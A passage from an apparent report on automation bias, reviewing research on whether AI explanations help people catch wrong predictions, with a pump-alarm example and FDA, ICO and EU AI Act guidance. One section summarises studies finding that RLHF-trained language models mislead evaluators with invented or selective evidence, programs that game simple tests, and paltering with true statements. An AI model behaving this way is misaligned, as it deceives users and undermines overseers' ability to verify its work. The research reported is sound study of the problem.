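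A small effect in either direction could still exist. Suppose operators followed 60% of wrong predictions without explanations and 55% with them. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, a plant would need about 1,500 responses to wrong predictions with explanations and another 1,500 without, each from a different operator. Most of these experiments had fewer responses, and repeated answers from the same person provide less information than the same number of answers from different people.

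Adding a feature attribution to the red panel may not reduce the number of shutdowns that operators order without checking the alarm, and removing it isn't a reliable way to make them more careful. An explanation's usefulness probably depends on what it helps the operator notice about the particular alarm.

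## When does an explanation help people catch a wrong prediction, and when does it only persuade them?

An explanation can help an operator catch a false alarm if it points to something they can check. Whether they check it depends on how much effort that takes and what they stand to lose by being wrong. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues based a theory of overreliance on this idea and tested it on 731 people solving mazes with an AI (*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, 2022).

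In one theory, someone who receives a prediction can accept it, check it, or do the task alone. Accepting takes almost no effort but sometimes leads to a mistake. Without an explanation, checking may take as much work as doing the task alone, and many people then accept the prediction to avoid the work. An explanation should reduce overreliance when it makes checking much easier than doing the task alone. It should make no difference when the task is easy or the explanation is hard to read.

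### What a check costs and what it saves

Vasconcelos and colleagues describe this trade-off in words. Written as an inequality, checking is worthwhile if:

cost of checking < chance that the prediction is wrong × chance that the check reveals this × loss avoided

The check also has to take less effort than doing the task alone, since otherwise the person could ignore the prediction and do the task themselves.

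Suppose the red panel is lit and the vibration trend leaves the operator unsure. A technician could diagnose the pump without the model by inspecting all of it, which would take 40 minutes. Stopping a healthy pump loses $60,000 of production. Letting a failing pump run until it breaks costs $500,000 more than stopping it in time. One alarm in ten is false. After a true alarm, the pump is equally likely to fail at any moment in the next 24 hours, so it has a 1 in 36 chance of failing during the inspection.

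Now suppose the panel also shows that the alarm is based mainly on the motor-current reading. An electrician can check that reading with a handheld meter in five minutes. The meter check reveals fewer false alarms than a full inspection, because some false alarms have causes other than a wrong current reading.

| | Full inspection | Check of the motor current |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 40 minutes | 5 minutes |
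| Share of false alarms revealed | 90% | 60% |
| Average saving per alarm | 0.1 × 0.9 × $60,000 = $5,400 | 0.1 × 0.6 × $60,000 = $3,600 |
| Average loss from the delay | 0.9 × 40/1,440 × $500,000 = $12,500 | 0.9 × 5/1,440 × $500,000 ≈ $1,600 |

The full inspection costs more than it saves, so an operator with no explanation does better to shut the pump down without checking it, even though one shutdown in ten will be unnecessary. An operator with the explanation does better to make the quick check, which saves more than it costs once about one alarm in 22 is false. The full inspection would save more than it costs only if more than about one alarm in five were false.

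The table assumes that neither check ever clears a failing pump. If the electrician's check did so for 1 in 100 true alarms, the average loss would rise by 0.9 × 0.01 × $500,000 = $4,500 per alarm, which is more than the benefit. So an explanation that leads operators to a quick but unreliable check could leave the plant worse off than no explanation.

These figures are also based on the plant's money, while operators decide based on how a check affects them personally. If they have to wake the electrician at 3 a.m. and nobody will thank them for the production they save, they may skip a check that the plant would want them to make.

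### Testing the theory with mazes

Participants in the maze experiments had to say which of four exits led out. A simulated AI suggested the right exit 80% of the time. People working alone in pilot tests were right 83.5% of the time, so participants had no strong reason to defer to the AI or ignore it. Some participants saw only the suggested exit, while others also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could find the error.

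In the largest mazes (50 by 50 squares), people who saw the path accepted fewer wrong suggestions than people who saw only the exit. The path made no clear difference in small mazes, as the theory predicts, or in medium-sized ones, where the researchers had expected it to help.

The researchers then made the explanation harder to use by writing the path out in words ("left, up, right") beside the maze. People accepted more wrong suggestions with the written path than with the highlighted one, and about as many as with no explanation. In another version, the highlighted path turned blue wherever the AI had gone through a wall. Nobody who saw this version accepted a wrong suggestion, but only 15 people saw it. Overreliance also fell when the researchers paid 50 cents for each correct answer instead of 1 cent.

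In the last experiment, 76 people could give up some of their pay to receive an explanation along with the suggestion. They gave up more in medium-sized mazes than in small ones, and more for a highlighted path than for a written explanation. This supports the claim that people value explanations for the effort they save. But in the earlier experiment, the highlighted path hadn't clearly reduced overreliance in medium-sized mazes, so people may be willing to pay for an explanation that does little to help them catch errors.

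The payment result is good evidence for the theory, because only the reward changed while the mazes and explanations stayed the same. The blue path is weaker evidence, because it shows that people reject a suggestion when they can see it is wrong, but the software had already checked it for them. The mazes were also unusually favourable to explanations, since every wrong suggestion had a visible flaw and people could recognise a wall without expertise.

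Vasconcelos and colleagues think their theory can also account for earlier failures. In Bansal and colleagues' experiments, for example, judging the tone of a review may have been too easy for an explanation to save any effort, and the explanations for the harder logic questions may have been too complicated to follow. This is plausible, but they proposed it after the results were known.

### Checking the answer, or only the reasons

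An explanation can be quick to read and still give people no way to tell whether the prediction is right. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let someone verify the prediction. The paper's standard is complementary performance, where the person and the AI together do better than either would alone.

In one of their examples, an AI is asked where Albert Einstein was born. It answers "Ulm" and highlights a sentence in a trusted source that says he was born there. Finding that sentence might have taken a while, but reading it takes seconds and confirms the answer.

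In their other example, the same kind of explanation fails to help people catch the error. An AI has to say whether a film review is positive or negative. It answers "positive" and highlights the reviewer's praise for the special effects. The review does contain that praise, but it goes on to criticise the characters and ends by calling the film terrible. To find out that the AI is wrong, the reader has to read the whole review, as they would have done without the AI.

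A feature attribution on the red panel is more like the film review. From "Vibration contributed 0.41", the operator learns which reading raised the alarm, but not whether the cause is a worn bearing or a loose sensor, since either can produce a high reading. A camera image of water running from a seal, shown with the prediction "seal leaking", would be more like the Einstein question, because the operator could check the prediction against the image.

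The operator can check the evidence for the pump model's alarm, but no explanation can fully verify the prediction, because it concerns the next 24 hours. Fok and Weld make a similar point about predicting whether a defendant will reoffend. Chance and unrecorded circumstances affect the outcome, so even a perfect check of the available facts would leave some doubt.

That can still be useful, but the result may support a conclusion in only one direction. In the simplest maze task, the question is whether any route exists. A valid path proves that one does, but a path through a wall shows only that this route fails. Similarly, a normal reading on the electrician's meter undermines an alarm based on motor current, but the pump could be failing for another reason.

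When a decision requires comparing options, people may also need an explanation for each one. Fok and Weld imagine a maze with three exits in which the AI has to pick the nearest. Showing the path to its chosen exit wouldn't help much, because the person would still have to find the other two routes. They expect that showing the shortest path to each exit would help, though they didn't test this. Similarly, if the plant could service only one of three pumps tonight, an operator told why the model chose pump B would still have to assess the other two.

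#### The evidence for verification

Fok and Weld support their argument with a table of 29 decision tasks from earlier experiments. They judged that the explanations let people verify the AI's answer in five of the tasks, and in all five, people and the AI together outperformed either alone. In the other 24 tasks, where they judged that the explanations did not allow this, the team outperformed both in only three. Even in those three, people did just as well when they saw only the AI's answers and confidence scores.

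The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves and already knew the results. Also, the five successful tasks were all mazes or questions with definite answers, so the explanations may have worked because of some other feature of those tasks. A better test would keep the task the same and vary only how easily people could verify the answer. Vasconcelos and colleagues came close to this by writing the path out in words.

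Fok and Weld accept that an explanation can sometimes help by exposing a serious flaw. For example, a doctor has good reason to distrust a lung cancer diagnosis based on a mark outside the lung. But they think this seldom improves decisions, because models often make wrong predictions for reasons that look sensible. People may also reject a correct prediction because its explanation looks wrong. Even a doctor who is right to distrust the model still has to make the diagnosis themselves, so the explanation hasn't saved them any work. Jabbour and colleagues' study of biased X-ray models illustrates the problem, since heatmaps that could highlight irrelevant areas did little to protect clinicians from the models' errors.

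An explanation that directs people to the right place can help them catch a wrong prediction. *AI as Teammate or Tool?* (Samu, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a review of 24 recent works, describes an experiment by Morrison and others (2023) on assessing damage after disasters. Explanations modelled on how people reason about causes made participants less likely to follow wrong predictions, but only when the AI had located the damage accurately. Presumably, participants could then look at the right part of the image and judge the damage themselves.

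Samu and colleagues also describe a mushroom-classification experiment by de Brito Duarte and others (2025), in which explanations helped groups more than individuals. Groups with explanations followed less of the AI's wrong advice, although they took longer to decide and still rejected some of its correct advice. Groups may benefit more because only one member has to notice a flaw and point it out. Fok and Weld cite older research which found that a group member with the right answer can persuade the others most easily when the answer can be shown to be correct.

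#### Does the explanation have to be faithful?

Fok and Weld conclude that, for a single decision, it matters more that an explanation helps someone verify the answer than that it is faithful to the model's computation. People often reach an answer by intuition and work out a justification afterwards. That justification may still prove the answer is right, even though it doesn't describe how they reached it.

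Suppose the pump model raises an alarm because of the old sensor type, but a separate program writes "bearing temperature has risen 12 degrees since midnight". The operator checks the bearing with a handheld thermometer and finds it dangerously hot. Shutting the pump down is then the right decision, even though the bearing had nothing to do with the model's alarm.

This works for tonight's decision, but it hides a fault that will cause more false alarms. Fok and Weld acknowledge that faithful explanations may, over time, help people learn what a system can do. An operator who had seen "sensor type B" in the explanations for several false alarms would know to doubt the next alarm that listed it.

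An operator can confirm that the statements in an explanation are true and still not know whether the prediction is right. In the film review example, the reviewer did praise the special effects. Likewise, the bearing may have warmed by 12 degrees, but perhaps because the weather was hot. The operator also needs to know whether the warming is strong evidence of a failure, and whether there is evidence against one.

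#### What to do when nobody can verify the answer

If operators can't verify a prediction, they have to decide whether to rely on the model or on their own judgement. Fok and Weld suggest calling their reliance appropriate if they follow the model when they should expect it to do better than they would, and reject its advice otherwise.

By this standard, the operator who skipped the 40-minute inspection made a good decision every time, including when the alarm was false. The usual definition judges a decision by whether the prediction was right. That is convenient for experiments, where researchers know the right answers, but it is a poor way to judge an individual operator's conduct.

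An explanation that doesn't help verify the answer also shouldn't make much difference to someone following this strategy, unless it reveals something new about when the model fails. If it does neither but still makes the person more willing to accept the prediction, it has only persuaded them.

### How an explanation persuades without informing

People sometimes respond to being given a reason, whatever the reason is. In a 1978 experiment by Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, an experimenter asked to go ahead of people who were about to use a photocopier. When the experimenter had five pages to copy, 60% of people agreed if they were given no reason, and 94% agreed if the experimenter claimed to be in a rush. Almost as many, 93%, agreed if the experimenter's reason was having to make copies, which is true of anyone at a photocopier.

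The empty reason stopped working when the favour was larger. With 20 pages to copy, 24% agreed whether they were given no reason or the empty one, but 42% agreed when told the person was in a rush. This fits the idea that people check more carefully when they have more to lose.

Eiband and others (2019) applied this idea to software that recommended meals. In their small laboratory study of 30 people, explanations with no real content produced about as much trust as real ones. In a plant, an empty explanation might be a label reading "the model raised this alarm because its analysis indicated a failure". The study measured trust, so it doesn't show that empty explanations make people follow more bad advice.

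The maze experiments provide some evidence that explanations don't always increase reliance simply by being there. If they did, people should have accepted more wrong suggestions with the written paths than with no explanation, but Vasconcelos and colleagues found no such difference. However, they had designed the experiment to limit the influence of trust, for example by avoiding any humanlike description of the AI, and a commercial product might well do the opposite.

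#### Feeling that one understands

Explanations can also make people overestimate how much they understand. In 2002 the psychologists Rozenblit and Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets, then to write down step by step how each one worked. Afterwards, they rated their understanding lower. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth.

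An operator who reads "bearing temperature contributed 0.41" may feel that they understand the alarm, but might find they can't say whether it would still be on if the bearing were ten degrees cooler. Asking this tests their understanding better than asking whether the explanation was clear.

An experiment by He and others (2025), described by Samu and colleagues, suggests that this can happen with AI. Participants made loan decisions, and some could discuss the AI's advice in conversation. Conversational explanations, including some from a language model, increased participants' confidence and trust, but also made them rely too much on the AI and understand less well which facts it had used. The effect was strongest when the explanations sounded fluent and human.

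A heatmap could create a similar impression by showing that the model responded to a sensible part of the image, even if the model misinterpreted what was there. Rezazade Mehrizi and others (2023) found that radiologists reading mammograms followed both right and wrong suggestions, whether they received no explanatory information, some or a lot. The extra information did little to protect them from the wrong suggestions, but this doesn't show that they took it as a sign of the AI's competence.

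Fok and Weld suggest another reason lists of important inputs seldom expose mistakes. A list that matches people's expectations confirms what they already believe, and if it doesn't match, they may find it easier to think of a reason for the discrepancy than to reconsider the prediction. For example, an operator who sees "sensor type B" at the top of the list might assume that type B sensors are fitted to older pumps, which fail more often. Even if that is true, it is weak evidence about the particular pump they are checking.

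A plant shouldn't rely on operators' opinions to judge whether its explanations work. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* distinguishes an explanation's utility, meaning whether it helps people achieve their goal, from its plausibility and faithfulness. Operators can say whether an explanation seems plausible, but to measure its utility, the plant would have to compare how many false alarms they catch with and without it.

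### Fluent reasons from language models

Language models usually give reasons for their answers without being asked. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* that this is partly because developers often train the models to produce answers people prefer, and people tend to prefer longer ones. As noted earlier, these reasons may not describe how the model reached its answer. They may also be hard to check for someone who doesn't know the subject.

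*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested how well people could judge a model's answers from its explanations. The 301 participants read answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 or GPT-4o and estimated the probability that each one was correct. The researchers also calculated the probability the model assigned to its answer, which participants couldn't see.

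To compare the two, they calculated how often a randomly chosen right answer received a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect judgement 1. The models scored between 0.75 and 0.78, but participants who read the models' ordinary explanations scored only about 0.6. The models' probabilities therefore contained useful information about which answers were wrong, but the explanations conveyed little of it.

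The researchers then varied the length of the explanations. Long ones typically had 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones had 24 to 34. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. On that task, people scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when they saw only how confident the model was, with no reasons. Matching the wording to the model's own confidence did help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

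Most participants lacked the expertise to answer the questions themselves. On the multiple-choice questions, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answer was right 39% of the time. Following the model was therefore reasonable, but their confidence in its longer answers was not justified.

#### Explanations, contradictions and sources

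Kim and colleagues tested whether people follow a language model's answers more often when it explains them. They gave 308 people factual questions such as "Do more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil?", together with answers supposedly from a new AI called Theta. Each participant saw eight answers, half of them wrong, and couldn't search the internet. Some answers came with an explanation, some with links to sources, some with both and some with neither. This is how often people gave the same answer as the AI:

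| | Answer only | With explanation | With sources | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI was right | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| AI was wrong | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |

People agreed with wrong answers so often partly because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong. Many participants would have given the same wrong answer alone, so these figures aren't overreliance rates in the narrower sense. The differences between the columns are more informative. Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. For wrong answers without sources, agreement rose by only 4.6 percentage points, which could be due to chance, but for wrong answers with sources it rose by 8.7 points.

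Participants could tell little from the explanations. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated how well the AI had justified its answer at 5.52 when it was right and 5.51 when it was wrong. Explanations also made them less curious. Among people who had received a wrong answer, 65% wanted to ask a follow-up question when they were given neither an explanation nor sources, compared with 28% when they were given an explanation.

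Some of the explanations contradicted the AI's answers. For example, one answer was that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but the explanation gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. People agreed with 69.7% of wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3% when it was consistent. People can spot a contradiction without outside knowledge, so this fits Fok and Weld's argument, though they still accepted most of the wrong answers. Only three of the 12 questions had contradictory explanations, and those questions may have differed from the others in other ways.

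When there was no explanation, sources reduced agreement with wrong answers from 78.2% to 68.2%, but 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When people opened a source for a wrong answer, they got the question right 37% of the time, compared with 24% when they ignored the links. Those who opened sources spent about two minutes on a question instead of one. They may also have been more careful to begin with, so reading the source may not account for the whole difference.

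In an earlier study, Kim and colleagues had 16 people think aloud while using ChatGPT. One question was how many grains of rice would be on the last square of a Go board if the first square held one grain and the number doubled on each square after it. ChatGPT assumed the wrong board size. One participant accepted its answer at first, but noticed and corrected the mistake after checking a source. The source helped because the error was in one simple fact, which was easier to check than the whole calculation.

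#### Models that learn to convince people

A language model's training may make its mistakes harder to catch. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, people compare or rate a model's answers, and a second model learns to predict their ratings. Developers then train the original model to produce answers that the second model rates highly. If people sometimes approve wrong answers because they sound convincing, this process can reward the model for sounding convincing even when it is wrong.

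*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training on human feedback teaches a model to persuade people that its wrong answers are right. In one task, the model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers. Evaluators had three minutes to decide which of two answers was correct, with the passage in front of them. In the other task, the model wrote computer programs, and evaluators had ten minutes to decide whether each program worked.

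RLHF made evaluators approve the answers more often, although the answers were hardly more accurate. When the researchers trained the model on general ratings from chatbot users, evaluators approved 70.2% of wrong answers about the passages, up from 46.7%. When they used ratings from a similar question-answering task, the figure rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. Approval of faulty programs rose by 18.3 percentage points.

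Before training, the models made more of the kinds of mistakes that people usually look for. Afterwards, they gave selected or invented evidence for wrong answers, and wrote programs that were harder to read but passed the evaluators' own simple tests. In terms of the inequality, evaluators still checked, but training had reduced the chance that a check would reveal a mistake.

We can't infer from these figures how often people would approve wrong answers from current systems. The models were small even for 2024, with about seven billion parameters each. Evaluators also had only three minutes, far too little time to read passages of about 5,000 tokens (several thousand words), so they depended heavily on the model's argument. For the programming task, the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests, after finding that people tend to write simple tests, so it is not surprising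 that the model learned to pass such tests without solving the problem. The result with general chatbot ratings is more worrying, because nobody had designed that reward around the evaluators' weaknesses in this task.

The results of a later experiment are consistent with Wen and colleagues' findings, although it didn't repeat their study. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared how an AI assistant misled users of a simulated marketplace before and after RLHF. One tactic was paltering, or using true statements selectively to create a false impression. After RLHF, paltering harmed the outcomes of users' decisions nearly twice as much as before and became the most harmful tactic measured, ahead of unsupported claims. Vague wording became less misleading, and the effect of empty rhetoric didn't change significantly.

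Paltering, or misleading people with true statements, is a particular problem for someone who tries to verify an explanation. Suppose a language model writes under the pump alarm that the bearing is 12 degrees warmer than yesterday and the motor is drawing more current than usual. The operator checks both statements, finds them true, and shuts the pump down. But the pump is healthy and the day is hot. To catch the mistake, the operator would have had to look at the vibration readings, which had been flat for six hours and were left out of the explanation.

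## What can operators be told about a system whose reasoning cannot be shown?

A vendor can tell operators which pumps the model learned from, how many of its alarms were false in tests, and when it tends to fail, even if it cannot explain why the model raised a particular alarm. This information stays the same from one alarm to the next, so operators can learn it before a shift instead of while responding to an alarm.

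Authorities in Britain, the United States and the European Union have each described what people should know about systems whose reasoning cannot be shown. Experiments have had mixed results on whether knowing it helps people catch wrong predictions.

### Six types of explanation

The most detailed list comes from *Explaining decisions made with AI*, which the UK's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), published in 2020 with the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science. It describes good practice and has no legal force of its own. The ICO has had it under review since Britain changed its data law in 2025. One part, *What goes into an explanation?*, distinguishes six types of explanation:

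| Type | What it covers | Example for the pump |
|---|---|---|
| Rationale | The reasons for a decision | Rising bearing temperature caused the alarm |
| Responsibility | Who built and manages the system, and who can review a decision | The reliability engineer reviews disputed alarms |
| Data | What data went into the decision and into the model | Tonight's four sensor readings, and the pump records used in training |
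| Fairness | Whether the system treats people equitably | No direct equivalent, but a similar check would show whether the model works equally well for every make of pump |
| Safety and performance | How accurate, reliable, secure and robust the system is | One alarm in ten was false in tests |
| Impact | What the system does to individuals and society | A false alarm costs a day's production |

The ICO also distinguishes information about how an organisation built and runs a system from information about a particular result. In the pump's data explanation, the training records are the first kind and tonight's readings are the second.

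Only the rationale depends on knowing how the model turned its inputs into an output, and the ICO says an organisation can't produce one without that knowledge. The vendor of an opaque pump model could provide nearly everything else, such as a list of tonight's readings, even if it couldn't say how much each one affected the output.

The guidance mainly covers explaining decisions to the people they affect, such as someone refused a loan, although it also mentions staff who use an AI's output. An operator needs the explanation before deciding what to do, whereas a loan applicant reads it after the decision to work out whether to challenge it.

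Operators have more use for facts that help them decide when to check the system's output than for reassurance. The ICO lists reassurance as one purpose of a data explanation and trust as one purpose of a fairness explanation, but reassuring an operator could do harm. In the used-car experiment by Matschak and colleagues, people who thought the AI was more competent tended to give up more right answers for its wrong ones. A page about how carefully the vendor collected its data might likewise lead operators to check less.

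### Why an average is not enough

Operators can be told that one alarm in ten is false, but this is of limited help because it applies equally to every alarm. Suppose the vendor tested the model on old records, and it raised 100 alarms, 10 of them false. Seven of the ten alarms raised within two days of someone replacing a sensor were false, compared with three of the other 90.

With the costs from the earlier example, the operator can again shut the pump down at once, spend five minutes checking the motor current, or order the slower but more thorough 40-minute inspection. The table shows the best response to each group of alarms, and how much it saves compared with shutting the pump down every time:

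| Alarms | False | Best response | Saving per alarm | Total saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100, treated alike | 10 | Five-minute check | $2,000 | $204,000 |
| 10 soon after a sensor replacement | 7 | Full inspection | $33,600 | $336,000 |
| 90 others | 3 | Shut down without checking | $0 | $0 |

An operator who knows only the average should make the quick check every time. One who knows about the sensor replacements should inspect the pump fully after a replacement and otherwise trust the alarm. The second approach saves about 65% more, although the model is the same and neither operator knows why it raised any particular alarm.

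Ten alarms are a small sample, so the true share of false alarms after a replacement could plausibly be from 35% to 93%. At 35%, the quick check would be slightly better than the full inspection, but either would still be better than shutting down without checking, so the advice to check is more reliable than the exact figure. The vendor also has to look for such patterns, and it can find them only if it records when technicians replace the sensors.

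### What the FDA asks medical software to disclose

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks for much of this information in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), its guidance on software that advises health professionals. The guidance explains which of these products escape regulation as medical devices. Under a 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, software has to meet four criteria to escape:

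1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from measuring equipment.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a professional's decision or offers recommendations.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for its recommendations independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

To meet the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling state the product's purpose, intended users and intended patients. It should list the inputs the software needs, how to obtain them and what quality they must be. It should also describe in plain language how the developers built and tested the algorithm, including the general method, the data used and the results of clinical studies. Clinicians can then judge whether those data resemble their own patients, and whether performance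 varied widely or went untested in any group. For each patient, the software should flag missing, corrupted or unexpected input data.

The FDA wants developers to give this background "regardless of the complexity of the software and whether or not it is proprietary". Under this guidance, a vendor shouldn't leave it out because the model is a neural network or a trade secret. The guidance isn't binding, and developers may meet the criterion in another way. The FDA also warns against overloading people, and suggests putting the information that matters most for the decision first and making the rest available on request.

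All this probably doesn't amount to reviewing the basis of a recommendation. A doctor who learns that the developers tested a model mostly on men over 60 has a good reason to be careful with its advice about a woman of 30, but learns almost nothing about whether its advice about a man of 65 is right. The FDA says it would also help clinicians to see how the software's logic applied to the patient, which an opaque model can't show.

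#### Urgent decisions

The FDA defines automation bias as "the propensity of humans to over-rely on a suggestion from an automated system". It mentions errors of both commission and omission, and says the bias increases when people must act urgently, because they don't have time to consider other information. Software for critical, time-sensitive decisions therefore cannot meet the fourth criterion, no matter how much its makers disclose.

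One of the FDA's examples is software that predicts a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events from facts such as weight, smoking and blood pressure. The FDA doesn't intend to regulate this software as a device, but it would if the software predicted the risk for the next 24 hours.

The pump model also uses repeated sensor readings to predict failure within 24 hours. If it monitored a patient, it would fail the first criterion because it uses repeated readings and the fourth because its predictions are urgent. The FDA would then regulate it as a device rather than rely on the user being well informed. The same approach makes sense for disclosure in general, because an information sheet does little to help someone who has no time to act on it.

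Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, a law firm's commentary on the guidance, calls this position controversial because doctors make urgent decisions all the time. Cooley also points out that the FDA cites only one journal article, from 2004, to support its concern about automation bias. This is a fair criticism of the guidance, but much more evidence supports the concern, including the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues.

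#### Single recommendations

The FDA has become more permissive about software that gives only one recommendation. According to Cooley, the 2022 version of the guidance required software to offer more than one to avoid regulation. Under the 2026 version, software that offers only one still fails the third criterion, but the FDA doesn't intend to enforce the rules against it if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. For example, software may recommend one antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics.

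The old rule had some support from research. Parasuraman and Manzey found that automation bias tends to increase when an aid gives specific instructions, and a list of options at least requires the doctor to choose. But if only one drug is suitable, the software would have to add unsuitable ones to make a list, and a doctor in a hurry could take the first. The new rule avoids this problem but makes the fourth criterion more important, because a doctor who sees one option has nothing on the screen to compare it with.

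### The European duty to keep people aware of the bias

The EU's AI Act mentions automation bias by name. Article 14, in the European Commission's consolidated text, applies to AI systems that the law classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring. Providers, the companies that develop these systems, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

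- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- "remain aware" of the tendency to rely on its output automatically or too much
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard or reverse its output, or decide not to use the system at all
- stop the system safely.

For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, at least two competent people must also separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

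These duties do not apply yet. According to "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (*National Law Review*, July 2026), an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of what people use them for, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. The amended text still includes the duty to keep overseers aware of automation bias.

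#### Objections to the duty

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe the Act is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias, and found no explanation in its history for why it names only automation bias. They mainly object that it gives the duty to the wrong party, or at least to only one of the right ones. Article 14 binds the provider, but the bias occurs among the staff of the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. In the pump example, the vendor designs the panel and writes the manual, but the plant decides how many pumps one operator watches and how long the shifts are.

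Another article of the law does require deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that this should include making those people aware of automation bias, though the article doesn't say so.

Laux and Ruschemeier also see a considerable risk that providers will treat their duty under Article 14 as a matter of notification. A provider could put "users may rely on this system too much" on page 40 of the manual and do nothing more. They argue that this would not be enough, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, so the measures have to actually reduce the bias. But a provider that is anxious to comply might attach warnings to every output. Overseers would then reject more correct outputs, which would harm the deployer and the people affected by its decisions.

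Enforcement would be difficult under either reading, because one bad decision seldom proves that someone was biased. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to depend on experts, who could examine what the overseers had been told or check time stamps to see whether they approved cases too fast to have read them.

Sometimes nobody can say what the unbiased decision would have been. In one example, ten men and ten women apply for a job, and an AI selects four of the men and three of the women for interviews. The women's selection rate is 75% of the men's, below the provider's minimum of 80% for fairness. The employer might still consider the selection fair, and it would then be unclear whether an overseer who accepted it had deferred to the AI or judged correctly.

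This is less of a problem for the plant. A pump either fails or keeps running, and if the operator stops it first, a mechanic can open and inspect it. The plant could therefore test each oversight arrangement for automation bias, which Laux and Ruschemeier call a possible "gold standard". They doubt that lawmakers would require such costly testing for every high-risk system, but a plant with records of 100 past situations could calculate its operators' overreliance rates in a few days.

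Another gap in the law is that providers may judge for themselves that some systems in sensitive fields don't count as high-risk, for example because a system only supports a human assessment. Article 14 then doesn't apply, although a system that only offers support can still produce automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that providers should have to consider the bias before claiming the exemption. They also want the technical standards that will accompany the law to refer to current research on how people work with AI, so that the required measures change with the evidence.

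### Do warnings work?

The law asks only for awareness, which would hardly matter if a warning were enough to make people catch errors. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments that tested this. Participants diagnosed an invented disease from images of supposed tissue samples, according to whether dark or light cells were more common. An AI labelled 60 samples for them. It was wrong about ten, all with the same 60–40 mix of colours. Participants then judged 25 more samples without the AI.

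In the first experiment, with 175 students, some learned beforehand that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, some that 80% were correct, and some nothing about its accuracy. In the other two, with about 440 people recruited online, some participants read a general warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. The last experiment added a group that had no AI. The table shows how often people misjudged the samples that the AI labelled wrongly:

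| | No information | "80% correct" | "20% wrong" | General warning | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 29% | 20% | 13% | – | – |
| Experiment 2 | 30% | – | – | 17% | – |
| Experiment 3 | 35% | – | – | 32% | 4% |

The first two experiments suggest that a single sentence can cut these errors by about half. The third experiment used the same general warning as the second, but the warning had almost no benefit. Across the second and third experiments combined, error rates were about 24% with the warning and 32% without it, so the warning probably helps a little. But even with the warning, people in the third experiment made eight times as many errors on these samples as people who had no AI.

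Vicente and Matute conclude that emphasising an AI's errors works better than emphasising its accuracy. Their results suggest this but don't establish it. The group that read "20% wrong" did significantly better than the uninformed group, but only in the second half of the AI-assisted samples. It did not do significantly better than the group that read "80% correct". An earlier study by Kim and Song, which they cite, found that people were less likely to accept an AI's recommendations if they knew its accuracy, however the researchers phrased it.

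Not knowing the error rate also doesn't seem to have been the main problem. At the end of the first experiment, participants estimated how often the AI had been wrong. The true figure was 16.7%. The uninformed group came closest, with an average estimate of 22%, while the people who had read "80% correct" guessed 35%. The uninformed group still followed the AI more than anyone else.

None of the warnings included the fact that all the AI's errors involved one kind of sample. With a message such as "Look twice when the colours are nearly equal", participants would have known where to direct their attention, much as an operator would from the fact about sensor replacements. It's a reasonable guess that this message would have worked better than a general one, but Vicente and Matute didn't test it.

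The warnings did not make people reject more of the AI's correct labels, but people had little reason to, since almost anyone could see the right answer on those samples. Operators often can't see the right answer, and might respond to the same warning by ignoring true alarms. Vicente and Matute advise caution, citing a study by Gaba and others in which a warning about bias made people trust a fair model less.

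People in the experiments also kept making the AI's mistakes after they stopped using it. In the last part of the third experiment, when nobody had the AI, people who had used it without a warning misjudged 24% of the samples with the mix it had got wrong, compared with 6% for people who had never used it. Those who had read the warning misjudged 15%, which was not significantly different from the 24%. If this also happens in the plant, an operator who has spent a year with a model that overlooks leaking seals may stop noticing leaks on pumps that have no model.

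#### More checking, but not better choices

The warnings told people that the AI could be wrong but not what to do about it. Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023), in *Check the box!*, tested a more practical warning. They asked 93 people, most of them psychology students, to act as personnel managers and choose five of ten applicants for each of two jobs. A dashboard rated the applicants, and for each job it overrated two and underrated one. Participants could find these errors only by opening the applicants' individual pages.

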